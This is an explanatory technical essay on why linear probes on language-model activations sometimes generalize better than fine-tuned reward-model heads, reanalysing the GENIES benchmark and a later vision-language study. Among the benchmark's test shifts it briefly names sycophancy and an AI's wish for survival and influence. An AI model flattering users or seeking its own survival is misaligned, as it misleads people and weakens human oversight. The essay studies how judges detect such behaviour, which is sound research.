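# Why probes on a language model's activations can generalize better than fine-tuned output heads: the shared concept direction explanation

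## What is being compared, and four explanations of the difference

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers a neural network computes internally. Training the probe leaves the network's weights unchanged. The more common way to turn a language model into a judge of text is fine-tuning, in which engineers attach a new output layer and train it, together with the network's weights, on labeled examples. Fine-tuning can adjust far more weights and normally produces the better judge on new examples of the training task. On unfamiliar tasks, the probe is sometimes better, as Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) found for judges of instruction-following in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*.

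One explanation is that the network already represents something like truth or response quality in a form that many tasks share, and that the probe reads this representation while fine-tuning learns peculiarities of the training set. Doubts about what probes read are nearly as old as the method. According to the short history in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image classifiers, Azaria and Mitchell applied probing to truthfulness in language models in 2023, and critics then showed that such probes failed on negated statements. The probes' advantage over fine-tuning is also far from general. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026), a model fine-tuned end to end beat linear probes on every benchmark, even though the probes' hyperparameters were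 tuned separately for each task.

### From text to a score

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a vector. The vectors pass through a series of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens into a token's vector, and a feed-forward block processes each vector separately. Both add their results to the existing vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation, written $h$ below; in Llama-3.3-70B it has 8,192 entries. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token's activation can depend on the whole text, and many methods read that activation. After the last layer, a matrix turns the activation into a score for every possible next token.

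A reward model replaces that final matrix with something that scores whole responses, higher for the ones people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the subject of the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this learned score takes the place of a reward from the environment. *CRISP* (2026) uses a standard construction. A linear layer with random starting weights reads the activation of the last token,

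$$r(x,y)=w\cdot h_{\text{last}}+b,$$

and training changes both that layer and the whole network beneath it. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred ($y^+$) and one not ($y^-$). The usual objective is the Bradley–Terry loss, which falls as the preferred response's score rises above the other's:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

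Many developers save memory by fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves each large weight matrix unchanged and trains a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices. LoRA still changes the activations, so a reward model trained with it counts as fine-tuned. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, trains a LoRA adapter along with the reward model's head.

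### Two linear readouts

With $\theta$ for the network's weights, the two methods look almost the same:

$$\text{probe: } s(x)=w\cdot h(x)\qquad\qquad \text{fine-tuned head: } s(x)=w\cdot h_\theta(x)$$

Probing trains $w$ alone, and fine-tuning trains $w$ and $\theta$ together. The probe and the fine-tuned head are both linear readouts of an activation, so a difference between linear and nonlinear readouts can't explain why the probe generalizes better. The two methods differ in whether the body of the network changes during training, where in the network the readout is applied, and how $w$ is determined.

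Fine-tuning can change the body of a model by different amounts. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) treats fine-tuning as fitting a linear function on fixed representations, partly because a linear model over gradient-derived features captures most fine-tuning of large language models. On that view, the fine-tuned head, like a probe, is a linear readout of a fixed representation, but its representation is much larger. Freezing some of the body gives mixed results. In *GRAM* (2025), it added 2.6 points on RewardBench, a test set for reward models, at 8 billion parameters, but gave no similar gain at 3 billion. It also lowered the larger model's score by 1.4 points on data like its training set.

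The choice of which layer to read matters even when the model's weights are frozen. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fitted linear reward heads on frozen vision-language models of four sizes. The best layer was never the top one, which is the layer a standard reward model reads. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the best layer scored 5.8 points higher than the top layer.

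That leaves the fitting of $w$. The simplest recipe is the mass-mean direction, which Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, define as the mean activation of the positive examples minus the mean of the negative ones:

$$w_{\text{mm}}=\mu^+-\mu^-.$$

For test data from the same distribution as the training data, the probe multiplies the difference between the class means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which corrects for overlapping features. For other test data, it uses the difference alone.

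The other common recipe is logistic regression. With labels $y_i=+1$ or $-1$ it minimizes

$$\sum_i \log\big(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot h_i}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method penalizes large weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\lambda w=\sum_i \sigma(-y_i\,w\cdot h_i)\;y_i h_i .$$

So the solution is also a difference between positive and negative examples, but each example is weighted in proportion to the probability the probe still gives to the wrong label. Li and colleagues derive the matching result for reward heads, where the Bradley–Terry loss on a frozen model is logistic regression on the differences between paired activations.

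With a heavy penalty, $w$ stays near zero and every example counts about equally, so with balanced classes $w$ points in the mass-mean direction. With a light penalty and linearly separable classes, hard examples dominate and $w$ tends to the direction with the widest gap between the classes. These two directions can differ greatly. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), the most heavily penalized probes had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the mean difference, while directions learned from 2,000 examples had a cosine similarity with it of only 0.32 at one token position and 0.21 at another.

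### A worked example with truth and length

Source data are the examples a method trains on, and target data are test examples from a different distribution. In-distribution accuracy means accuracy on held-out source data. Many papers instead report AUROC, which *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) defines as the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. An AUROC applies only to the property being tested. The probes in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) detected injected errors with an AUROC above 0.98, but the same readings were no better than guessing (0.47 to 0.53) at predicting whether an error would turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

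Suppose activations have two coordinates, one for truth and one for length. The source data are four responses, and the true ones tend to be longer. Two target responses reverse this pattern.

| Response | Truth | Length | Score with mass-mean $w=(4,2)$ | Score with logistic limit $w=(1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: true, long | 2 | 3 | 14 | 2 |
| Source: true, short | 2 | −1 | 6 | 2 |
| Source: false, long | −2 | 1 | −6 | −2 |
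| Source: false, short | −2 | −3 | −14 | −2 |
| Target: true, very short | 2 | −5 | −2 | 2 |
| Target: false, very long | −2 | 5 | 2 | −2 |

Both methods separate the true and false responses in the source data perfectly. The mean of the true responses is (2, 1) and that of the false ones is (−2, −1), so the mass-mean direction puts half as much weight on length as on truth, and its AUROC on the target pair is 0. Lightly penalized logistic regression puts no weight on length. The short true response and the long false one are harder to classify, so it counts each of them three times as heavily as each of the easier ones, and the length components cancel.

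The correct ranking depends on the training data including a short true response and a long false one. If we move the first to (2, 1) and the second to (−2, −1), every true response is longer than every false one. The mass-mean direction becomes (4, 4), the logistic direction tends to (2, 1), and both rank the target pair in the wrong order. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) calls this perfect aliasing because the two labels agree on every training example, so the training data cannot determine which one the probe measures.

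Logistic regression does not always do better than the difference of means, either. Marks and Tegmark describe a case where a second feature varies independently of truth but its direction overlaps with the truth direction. In that case, the difference of means points along the truth direction, while the logistic regression direction tilts away from it to cancel the overlap.

Fine-tuning can also stretch the axes, for example by making the body multiply the length coordinate by a factor $a$. The effect of $a$ on the score is proportional to the head's current weight on length, so if the random starting head favors length, training on these four responses will tend to enlarge length in the activations as well as in the head. Training a probe leaves the axes at the scale set by pretraining.

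### Four explanations

The shared-direction explanation makes two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that the frozen model has a task-general direction in activation space, which separates good from bad examples in many unrelated tasks, and that a probe fitted on source data finds it. The second is that the fine-tuned head fails because it fits dataset-specific cues, which are features such as length that predict the label in the source data but not in general.

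The claim about the probe has two parts, that a general truth direction exists and that training on narrow data finds it, and the first can be true without the second. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes fitted on ordinary kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on lies told to flatter a user, while a probe fitted on all the domains together did well on all of them.

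Fine-tuning can use shared structure. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, gave models arbitrary new labels for known facts (places in Europe become "crab", places in Asia "zebra") and fine-tuned all the weights on some of the places. Accuracy on the held-out places correlated with how well a linear probe could read the original fact before fine-tuning (0.87 to 0.92 within each of eleven models). The claim about cues must therefore also assume that the cue was easier to fit than the general direction. Frozen heads rely on cues too. On one benchmark category where length predicts the answer, the heads of Li and colleagues scored 0.998 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.187 on the 8-billion one, because the sign of their dependence on length had flipped.

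In the feature-distortion explanation, fine-tuning changes the model's features for inputs like the source data but leaves the features for other inputs largely unchanged. The head is trained on the changed features, so it gives wrong outputs on the unchanged ones. This can happen without any misleading cue. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, proved this for a two-layer linear network and saw the matching pattern in image classifiers. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) applies the idea to reward models and attributes the distortion to the head's random initialization.

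Under the weak-fit explanation, the probe relies on the same misleading cue as the fine-tuned head, but less closely. In the experiments of Clymer and colleagues, in-distribution accuracy was 0.86 for the best-scoring probe and 0.94 for LoRA. If all of this accuracy came from one cue, and the target data reversed that cue, the probe would score 0.14 and the fine-tuned head 0.06. The probe would score higher, but both would do worse than random guessing.

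The last possibility is that the comparison was unequal in readout location, tuning effort or data. The probe just mentioned averaged readings from 48 attention heads, selected for their accuracy on source data, while the LoRA model read one activation at the top. Such choices can change results considerably without any fine-tuning. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour*, a monitor that averaged over all layers had an AUROC of 0.65. Reading the mean-difference direction at a single layer raised it to 0.741, and learning the direction raised it to 0.806. Selection can also leak target information. Ying and colleagues picked their layer and probe type by performance across domains, which is reasonable for studying geometry but would give a probe an unfair advantage over a head that saw only source data. Differences in training data can affect generalization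 even when a benchmark shows little difference. Li and colleagues trained two heads on disjoint subsets of one dataset, and these nearly tied on one benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations.

### Telling them apart

These explanations can all be partly right in the same experiment, and in-distribution accuracy and transfer alone rarely distinguish them. Random directions are a simple control, since a probe that has found a concept should clearly outperform them. The control needs many random directions, because a single one may line up by luck with one of the dimensions along which the activations vary. Ying and colleagues estimate that their activations have fewer than 100 such effective dimensions out of 8,192.

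A more informative test keeps the fine-tuned body but replaces its head with a new one, fitted on the source data by the probe's method. If the new head transfers well, the body still contains the needed information and the old head used the wrong direction. Poor transfer is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning may have distorted the features or may have strengthened the cue so much that any head fitted on the source data uses it. Running the original probe unchanged on the fine-tuned body helps distinguish these possibilities. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports results for both refitted and unchanged probes after reinforcement learning. In ten runs, the unchanged probe for whether a problem is derivable kept an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, likewise found that probes for harmful requests still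 worked after instruction tuning.

Refitting alone can give misleading results. Jayabahu kept a model's weights fixed and changed only the system prompt. On the same trials, a refitted probe scored 0.080 and one that was not refitted scored 0.986, although both had scored perfectly on held-out examples of the kind used for fitting.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for the difference. "Head" means the fine-tuned head, and "new head" means a head fitted on source data by the probe's method.

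| Explanation | In-distribution accuracy | Transfer to target data | Random direction | New head on the tuned body | Removing the cue from source data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | Head equal or higher | Probe well above chance on unrelated tasks; head drops where the cue fails | Near chance, far below the probe | Transfers well if the direction survives tuning and the cue has not grown | Head improves a lot, probe little |
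| Feature distortion | Head higher | Head worse the less the target inputs resemble the source, cue or no cue | Near chance, below the probe | Still transfers badly | Little change |
| Weak fit | Probe clearly lower | Probe ahead only where the cue misleads, and then at or below chance | As good as the probe or better where the cue reverses | Improves only as far as it fits the source less closely | Gap closes |
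| Unequal comparison | Depends on layer and tuning | Gap shrinks once layer, effort and data match | No prediction | Matches the probe when it also reads the probe's layer | Gap stays |

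## The 2023 benchmark that showed the gap, recomputed shift by shift

For reward models, the claim that probes generalize better goes back to the GENIES benchmark, which Clymer and colleagues built to study a problem in supervising capable AI systems. People can check whether a grocery list suits a request for healthy food, but they can't always check whether a plan for scientific research is any good. Developers could train a reward model only on requests that people can check and hope it scores the rest correctly. Nobody can measure directly whether that works, so the benchmark substitutes pairs of checkable tasks, one for training and one for testing.

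### The shifts and the score

The full collection has 69 such pairs, or distribution shifts. Extreme shifts are large changes, such as from training on Python programming to testing on US history, or from easy problems to hard ones. Each of the other shifts is designed to catch one suspected error, such as a preference for answers that flatter the user. The paper calls these "probing" shifts, but "trap shifts" is less confusing because they have nothing to do with probes.

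The benchmark itself consists of 15 of the 69 shifts, nine extreme and six trap. Clymer and colleagues picked them for variety and because standard fine-tuning generalized poorly on them. That is a sensible way to make a hard benchmark, but it can make comparisons unfair to standard fine-tuning, because some of its low scores will be bad luck on a particular shift that other methods may not share. Eight of the 15 shifts also have the same training set, a mixture of general instructions and multiple-choice exam questions, so the results are not all independent.

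Each example has an instruction and two responses. The judge has to pick the response that follows the instruction better, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Each training set has up to 650 examples. ChatGPT wrote many of the responses. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with 93.8% of the labels on average. Agreement was much lower, 14 out of 23, on one of the 15 test sets, where the task is to guess which of two Reddit comments received more upvotes.

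The benchmark's score, differential elicitation (DE), combines three accuracies on the target data:

- $S$ is the accuracy of a judge trained on the source data.
- $Z$ is the accuracy of the untrained model, which picks the response with the higher average log probability per token.
- $T$ is the accuracy of the best available method after training on up to 650 examples of the target task itself. It serves as an estimate of what the model is capable of.

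$$\text{DE}=\frac{S-Z}{T}$$

A judge that raises accuracy from 50% to 70% on a task where 100% is possible scores 0.20. In some target sets, the right answer always goes with particular prompts, so a model trained on them could exploit that pattern. Clymer and colleagues measured $T$ for these sets on a version without the pattern. LoRA was the best method for 81% of target sets when it could train on them.

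On any one shift, $Z$ and $T$ are the same for every method, so the difference in DE between two methods is $(S_1-S_2)/T$. Since $T$ is close to 1 on most shifts, this is usually close to the difference in accuracy. A single method's DE is harder to interpret. Random guessing is right half the time on every shift, but its DE is 0.52 on one shift and −0.28 on another, because the untrained model does very badly on the first and well on the second.

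### How each method builds a judge

All the methods start from LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. Clymer and colleagues think the compression lowered accuracy by about 5%.

The fine-tuned judge is a standard reward model, trained with LoRA for 100 steps of 32 examples each, about five passes through the data. Most runs converged within 50 steps and then began to overfit, so the researchers saved a copy every 25 steps and kept the one with the lowest evaluation loss. They took the learning rate from earlier work and did not tune it for this model.

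The probe with the best score is mass mean shift (MMS), a relative of the mass-mean direction. It reads the outputs of individual attention heads at the last token, before these outputs join the main activation. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fit a separate logistic classifier on each head's output, using the source data, and keep the 48 heads whose classifiers are most accurate.
2. For each of these heads, compute the mass-mean direction $w_k$ of its outputs, with the better responses as the positive examples.
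3. For a new pair of responses, take the difference $d_k$ between the two outputs of head $k$, and average the cosine similarities:

$$\text{score}(R_1,R_2)=\frac{1}{48}\sum_{k=1}^{48}\frac{w_k\cdot d_k}{\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert d_k\rVert},\qquad d_k=h_k(R_1)-h_k(R_2)$$

A positive score means that $R_1$ is the better response.

MMS therefore uses 48 directions in 48 separate spaces, rather than one direction in activation space. It also isn't quite a linear readout, because dividing by $\lVert d_k\rVert$ keeps each head's contribution between −1 and 1, however far apart the two responses are. This may matter when the target data contain extreme values of a cue. If one response is far longer than the other, a head that tracks length can still contribute no more than 1, whereas in an ordinary linear score its contribution could outweigh all the others combined.

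Linear artificial tomography (LAT) also uses differences of means, but it uses the activations of the 16 best layers instead of head outputs. Clymer and colleagues tried it with two prompts. One was the plain prompt that MMS uses. In the other, they told the model to consider how far the response follows the instruction, and they applied the probe to the activation at the end of the phrase "followed the instruction".

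Two other methods look for truth by adding the question "Does the response successfully follow the instruction?" to the text and running the model once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses no labels and looks for a direction along which the two versions behave like a statement and its negation, whose probabilities must add up to one.

Contrastive representation arithmetic (CRA) uses the labels. With $P$ for the preferred response, $D$ for the other one, and $y$ and $n$ for the added answers, its direction is the average of

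$$\big[\phi(P^y)-\phi(P^n)\big]-\big[\phi(D^y)-\phi(D^n)\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the activation. "Yes" is true after the preferred response and false after the other one. The first bracket should therefore contain "true minus false" plus "Yes minus No", and the second "false minus true" plus "Yes minus No". Subtracting leaves only truth, counted twice. Any effect of the response's length or style should also cancel, because both terms in a bracket contain the same response. That holds only if such effects simply add to the effect of the answer.

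Like a probe, prompt-tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it uses gradient descent to train a few vectors placed before the text. Few-shot classification puts five source examples in the prompt and then picks the more probable response, as the untrained model does.

### The headline result

| Method | Mean DE on the 15 shifts | In-distribution accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
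| MMS | 0.15 | 86% | 0.30 |
| LAT, plain prompt | 0.10 | 84% | 0.29 |
| CRA | 0.10 | 85% | 0.29 |
| LoRA | 0.08 | 94% | 0.37 |
| CCS | 0.07 | 53% | not given |
| LAT, prompt about instructions | 0.05 | 80% | 0.29 |
| "Random" | 0.02 | 50% | 0.01 |
| Few-shot | 0.01 | 61% | 0.49 |
| Prompt-tuning | 0.01 | 84% | 0.33 |
| Untrained model | 0.00 | 55% | 0.50 |

The MMS probe scores 0.15 and LoRA scores 0.08, although LoRA is much more accurate in-distribution. A method that reached $T$ on every shift would score 0.48, so the probe achieves less than a third of the maximum and LoRA about a sixth.

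The paper averages the in-distribution column over the benchmark's target tasks, so the column seems to give the accuracy of judges trained and tested on the same target task, rather than the source accuracy of judges later tested on a different task. The untrained model's 55% in this column fits that reading, since its accuracy on source data averaged 67% for trap shifts and 78% for extreme ones. The column still shows that LoRA fits a given task more closely than the probe does, but not how closely either method fitted the source data of a particular shift.

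Clymer and colleagues start from the view that fine-tuning mostly does not teach a language model new concepts, so good generalization depends on drawing out the right representation from those the model already has. The probe's lead seems to support that view, and they say methods that read internal representations generalize better than standard fine-tuning. But the probe, MMS, was close to random or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts, and they concluded that its direction often has little to do with following instructions.

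Neither frozen weights nor a looser fit is enough for good transfer. Prompt-tuning keeps every weight fixed and has the same in-distribution accuracy as LAT with the plain prompt, yet it scores no better than chance on the benchmark. Where a probe reads the model also matters a good deal. MMS and LAT with the plain prompt both use differences of means on the same texts, but changing from attention heads to layers lowers the score by 0.05, which is most of the gap between MMS and LoRA. Asking the model explicitly about instruction-following lowers LAT's score by another 0.05, which would be surprising if the probe were reading a clean representation of that concept.

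### Where the lead comes from

MMS averages 0.145 across the 15 shifts and LoRA averages 0.080, which agrees with the rounded summary. MMS therefore leads by 0.065, although LoRA is ahead on 8 of the shifts. The MMS lead falls to about 0.025 without the shift in which the better answers are short in training and long in testing, and to about zero if the sycophancy shift is also removed.

The results vary so much across shifts that their average is not very informative. If the 15 shifts were independent samples of the changes a judge might encounter, the standard error of the mean lead would be at least 0.048, so a mean lead of 0.065 could easily be due to chance. The shifts also share a training set, which reduces the effective number of samples below 15.

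Accuracies are easier to interpret than DE, and the coin's score makes it possible to estimate them. A coin has $S=0.5$, so subtracting its DE from a method's DE removes $Z$:

$$S=0.5+T\,(\text{DE}-\text{DE}_{\text{coin}})$$

The accuracies in the next table are estimates, not published results. For sycophancy and for the questions that request wrong answers, they come from published values of $Z$ and $T$. The others come from the formula above, assuming $T$ is close to 1. They could be off by a few points because the published scores have only two decimals and $T$ may be lower on some shifts.

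| Trap in the test data | DE, coin | DE, MMS | DE, LoRA | Accuracy, MMS | Accuracy, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer is longer (shorter in training) | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 60% | 0% |
| Sycophancy | 0.00 | 0.23 | −0.10 | 74% | 42% |
| Instruction asks for a wrong answer | 0.36 | −0.08 | −0.09 | 10% | 10% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 54% | 64% |
| Wish for survival and influence | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 54% | 64% |
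| Offer of a reward for disobeying | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 49% | 50% |
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 50% | 38% |

On the six trap shifts, the probe is on average no better than chance, and it beats LoRA because LoRA is worse than chance. CCS has the highest mean on these shifts, 0.26, but its in-distribution accuracy of 53% suggests that it had barely learned to tell good responses from bad ones. On a benchmark built around misleading cues, a method can score higher by ignoring those cues, even if it has learned nothing more useful.

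The results from the common training set are hard to explain with any single concept. When the instruction asks for a wrong answer, both judges still pick the correct one about nine times in ten. That rules out a direction for following instructions and is what a direction for truth would produce. But a direction for truth should also do well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, and the probe gets about 54% there, lower than LoRA.

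On the nine extreme shifts, the two methods perform almost equally well. The remaining scores imply a mean DE of about 0.115 for MMS and 0.09 for LoRA, or accuracies of roughly 70% and 68%, and LoRA scores higher on five of the nine. The probe does generalize to unfamiliar tasks here, since 70% is well above chance, but the fine-tuned head generalizes almost as well, so there is little difference for the shared-direction explanation to account for.

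The paper also reports averages for extreme and trap shifts that must cover more than the chosen 15, because LoRA averages 0.13 on trap shifts there and 0.06 in the table above. In these wider averages, MMS and LoRA tie at 0.07 on extreme shifts. On trap shifts, MMS scores 0.17, LoRA 0.13 and the coin 0.10. MMS therefore leads LoRA by 0.04 on the wider set of trap shifts, compared with 0.13 on the chosen ones. LoRA is 0.03 above the coin on the wider set and 0.13 below it on the chosen ones, while MMS is 0.07 above the coin on the wider set and level with it on the chosen ones. Choosing shifts on which fine-tuning does badly would have this effect.

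### From short answers to long ones

For the length shift, the preferred response is always the shorter one in the training data and always the longer one in the test data. The training set is therefore a case of Jayabahu's perfect aliasing between quality and shortness.

The published scores determine the accuracies on this shift fairly closely. A coin's DE of 0.52 means $(0.5-Z)/T$ is about 0.52. Since $Z$ can't be negative, $T$ can't be much above 0.96, and if $T$ is close to that value, $Z$ is close to zero. LoRA's DE of 0.00 means its accuracy matches $Z$, so it is also close to zero. MMS's accuracy is about $0.5+0.96\times 0.11$, or 60%.

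LoRA's result is what a judge would get by always choosing the shorter response. The untrained model does equally badly, so this shift alone doesn't show whether LoRA relies on length or on something the untrained model also favors. The probe's 60% is far below the accuracy of about 96% that the same model reaches when trained on the target task. A probe that had found a direction for quality ought to come near that figure.

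Most of the probe's advantage here therefore comes from following the misleading cue less closely. Of its 60-point lead in accuracy over LoRA, 50 points are the difference between zero and chance, which random guessing would also have gained. Replacing the probe with random guessing on this one shift would reduce its lead on the whole benchmark only from 0.065 to about 0.058.

This fits the weak-fit explanation better than the idea that the probe found the concept, though not perfectly. A probe that read only length, but less accurately than LoRA, should still score below 50% once length reverses, so to reach 60% it must have picked up something else that helps. The probe plausibly resembles the mass-mean direction in the earlier example with truth and length, which puts weight on both. Here the contributions of quality and length would roughly cancel, with quality slightly ahead, and the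 cap on each head's contribution may keep length from dominating. Some heads may respond to quality and others to length, and selecting heads by source accuracy can't separate the two when both predict the training labels.

On one of the extreme shifts, the MMS probe again beats LoRA, but both rank most pairs the wrong way round. The coin scores 0.38, MMS 0.22 and LoRA 0.09, so the probe leads by 0.13. These scores imply accuracies of roughly 35% for MMS and 22% for LoRA.

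A comparison with random directions would help show how much the probe's 60% means, but the benchmark does not seem to contain one. Clymer and colleagues don't define the row they call "Random", and its in-distribution accuracy of 50% and calibration error of 0.01 fit coin flips much better than a fixed direction. Random directions would also average 50% on any shift, because reversing a direction turns every right answer into a wrong one, so the accuracies of $w$ and $-w$ add up to 100%. Judging whether 60% is unusual therefore requires the spread of accuracies across many random directions, particularly here, where the test pairs all differ in length in the same way.

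The fairest version of this control would choose the sign of each random direction by its accuracy on the source data. On the length shift, this would favor signs that give short answers higher scores, so the control would probably fall below 50% on the target data. The probe's 60% would look more impressive against that baseline than against chance.

### Evidence that the probe found something real

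MMS, LAT and CRA all have lower calibration errors than LoRA, about 0.30 against 0.37. Calibration error measures the gap between a judge's stated confidence and its accuracy. Clymer and colleagues sorted predictions into five bins by confidence, compared average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and took the root mean square of the differences. A judge that has found the right concept should be well calibrated. But a judge that fits its training data loosely will also be less confident, and this alone improves calibration on shifts where accuracy is close to 50%. The coin, for example, has almost no calibration error. The probes also had an advantage because a logistic function fitted on source data converted their cosine similarities into probabilities, while LoRA's probabilities come straight from its scores.

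Among the probes that use labels, ranking by in-distribution accuracy gives nearly the same order as ranking by transfer. MMS has 86% accuracy and a transfer score of 0.15, CRA has 85% and 0.10, LAT with the plain prompt has 84% and 0.10, and LAT with the other prompt has 80% and 0.05. Clymer and colleagues suggest that these methods draw on the same representation and differ mainly in how well they extract it. If the probes were all relying on misleading cues, a better fit should have hurt performance on the trap shifts, so this pattern is evidence against weak fit as the whole explanation. However, the evidence comes from four closely related methods whose accuracies span six percentage points, and CCS does not fit the pattern, since it transfers better than one version of LAT with an in-distribution accuracy of only 53%.

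They also found that DE correlates strongly across nearly all methods and took this as a sign that the methods use similar representations. Much of that correlation arises because every method's DE on a shift subtracts the same $Z$, so even the DE of random guessing rises and falls with the others'. Plain accuracy doesn't subtract $Z$, and it also correlates across nearly all the methods. This suggests that the probe and the fine-tuned head often succeed and fail on the same shifts, which fits poorly with the idea that the probe has found a general concept and the head a peculiarity of the training set.

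The strongest evidence for the probe comes from the test for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinions. LoRA scores 42% and chance is 50%, while MMS scores about 74% and LAT with the plain prompt about 90%. Weak fit alone can't explain scores that high. But CRA, whose formula should isolate truth better than the others, scores only about 30%. And when Clymer and colleagues replaced six of LoRA's 650 training examples with sycophancy examples, its generalization to this test changed completely. The original training data evidently don't determine how a judge will generalize here, and because the right answers in this test correlate with particular prompts, a small change in a judge's direction can change many verdicts at once. A random direction might also reach 74% by luck, though 90% would be much less likely.

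## Whether the gap appears in later models and tasks

The GENIES results come from one compressed model, and most of the probe's lead came from two shifts. Later studies can show whether the lead was peculiar to that benchmark only if the probe and the fine-tuned model start from the same network, learn from the same labels and are tested on data unlike the training data. Many results that favor probes don't meet these conditions, often because they compare the probe with a prompted model that was never trained on the labels.

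A 2026 study by Li and colleagues comes closest to a fair comparison, and neither method was better overall. Fine-tuning beat the probe on one set of training pairs, but the probe matched or beat fine-tuning on another.

### Reward models for image descriptions

The vision-language models in this study belong to the Qwen3-VL family, and the probe's input is the average activation of all the response's tokens at one intermediate layer. Li and colleagues used two kinds of training pairs. The first kind comes from RLAIF-V, a public collection of preference pairs whose labels come from AI feedback. The second kind pairs a human-written caption with a copy in which a program has changed something, such as the color of a fence. These pairs need no labels because the original always counts as the better one.

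The tests are two public benchmarks of preference pairs, Multimodal RewardBench (4,711 pairs) and VL-RewardBench (1,247 pairs). RLAIF-V overlaps with 326 of the VL-RewardBench pairs, so the fairest comparison uses the other 921. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the table gives the percentage of pairs that each judge ranked correctly after training on the same 15,000 RLAIF-V pairs.

| Judge | Held-out RLAIF-V pairs | Multimodal RewardBench, all | Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | VL-RewardBench, no overlap |
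|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 55.1 | 57.7 | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| Fully fine-tuned model | 63.7 | 68.6 | 61.3 | 72.7 |

The fine-tuned model scores higher in every comparison. Its 10.9-point lead on the whole of Multimodal RewardBench is partly misleading, because the benchmark includes a safety category in which the score depends largely on response length. The five categories in the table exclude that category and visual question answering. The published scores imply that these five contain about 64% of the pairs, so roughly 60% of the 10.9-point lead comes from the other 36%. The 6.9-point lead on the five categories is a better measure of the difference in judgment.

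The probe had an advantage in tuning. Li and colleagues trained it for about 14 passes through the data and the fine-tuned model for about 7, and they had chosen the probe's layer using the labels of Multimodal RewardBench. They report only one run of each method, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

The probe did little better than guessing even on held-out pairs from its own training set. If the frozen model has a general direction for response quality, training this probe on these pairs at this layer did not recover it. The probe's looser fit did not help it transfer, since the method that fitted the source data better also transferred better.

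The results on the edited captions look quite different. With the 2-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 68.2% on all of Multimodal RewardBench, while a fully fine-tuned model from an earlier series of runs scored 58.2%. Length may again explain much of the gap. The fine-tuned model scored 45.1% in the safety category, whereas a probe of the same size, trained on a larger set of edited captions, scored nearly 100%. That category contains about 11% of the pairs, so the difference there could account for about 6 of the 10 points.

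The fine-tuned model catches up on this benchmark at 8 billion parameters. At that size, the probe's score in the safety category collapses because of the flipped dependence on length described earlier, so the tie may be due more to length than to any improvement in fine-tuning. At 32 billion parameters the probe leads on VL-RewardBench, but Li and colleagues stopped the fine-tuning there at step 150 of a planned 400.

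### Why the training pairs matter so much

The edited captions are much easier for the probe, which scores 82% to 92% on held-out pairs of the same kind, depending on the edits, compared with 55% on RLAIF-V. Fine-tuning can add less when a linear readout of the frozen model already separates the two responses.

Li and colleagues also give a simplified model of what a judge can learn from different pairs. Suppose each caption has a topic $t$ and is either correct or incorrect, and a share $\eta$ of captions is correct whatever the topic. If the rejected responses are captions of other images, the best possible score for image $x$ is, up to a constant,

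$$s(x,t)=\log\frac{p_x(t)}{p(t)},$$

where $p_x(t)$ is the probability of the topic for this image and $p(t)$ is its probability across all images. Correctness has dropped out, so the judge learns only whether a caption is on topic. If the rejected response is instead the same caption with its correctness reversed, the best score puts the correct version ahead by

$$\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta},$$

which is about 2.2 when 90% of the original captions are correct.

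The argument holds however the judge computes its score, so it applies to fine-tuned models as well as probes. A fully fine-tuned judge trained with only other images' captions as rejected responses reached 99% accuracy on such pairs. On Multimodal RewardBench it scored 55.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 56.3%.

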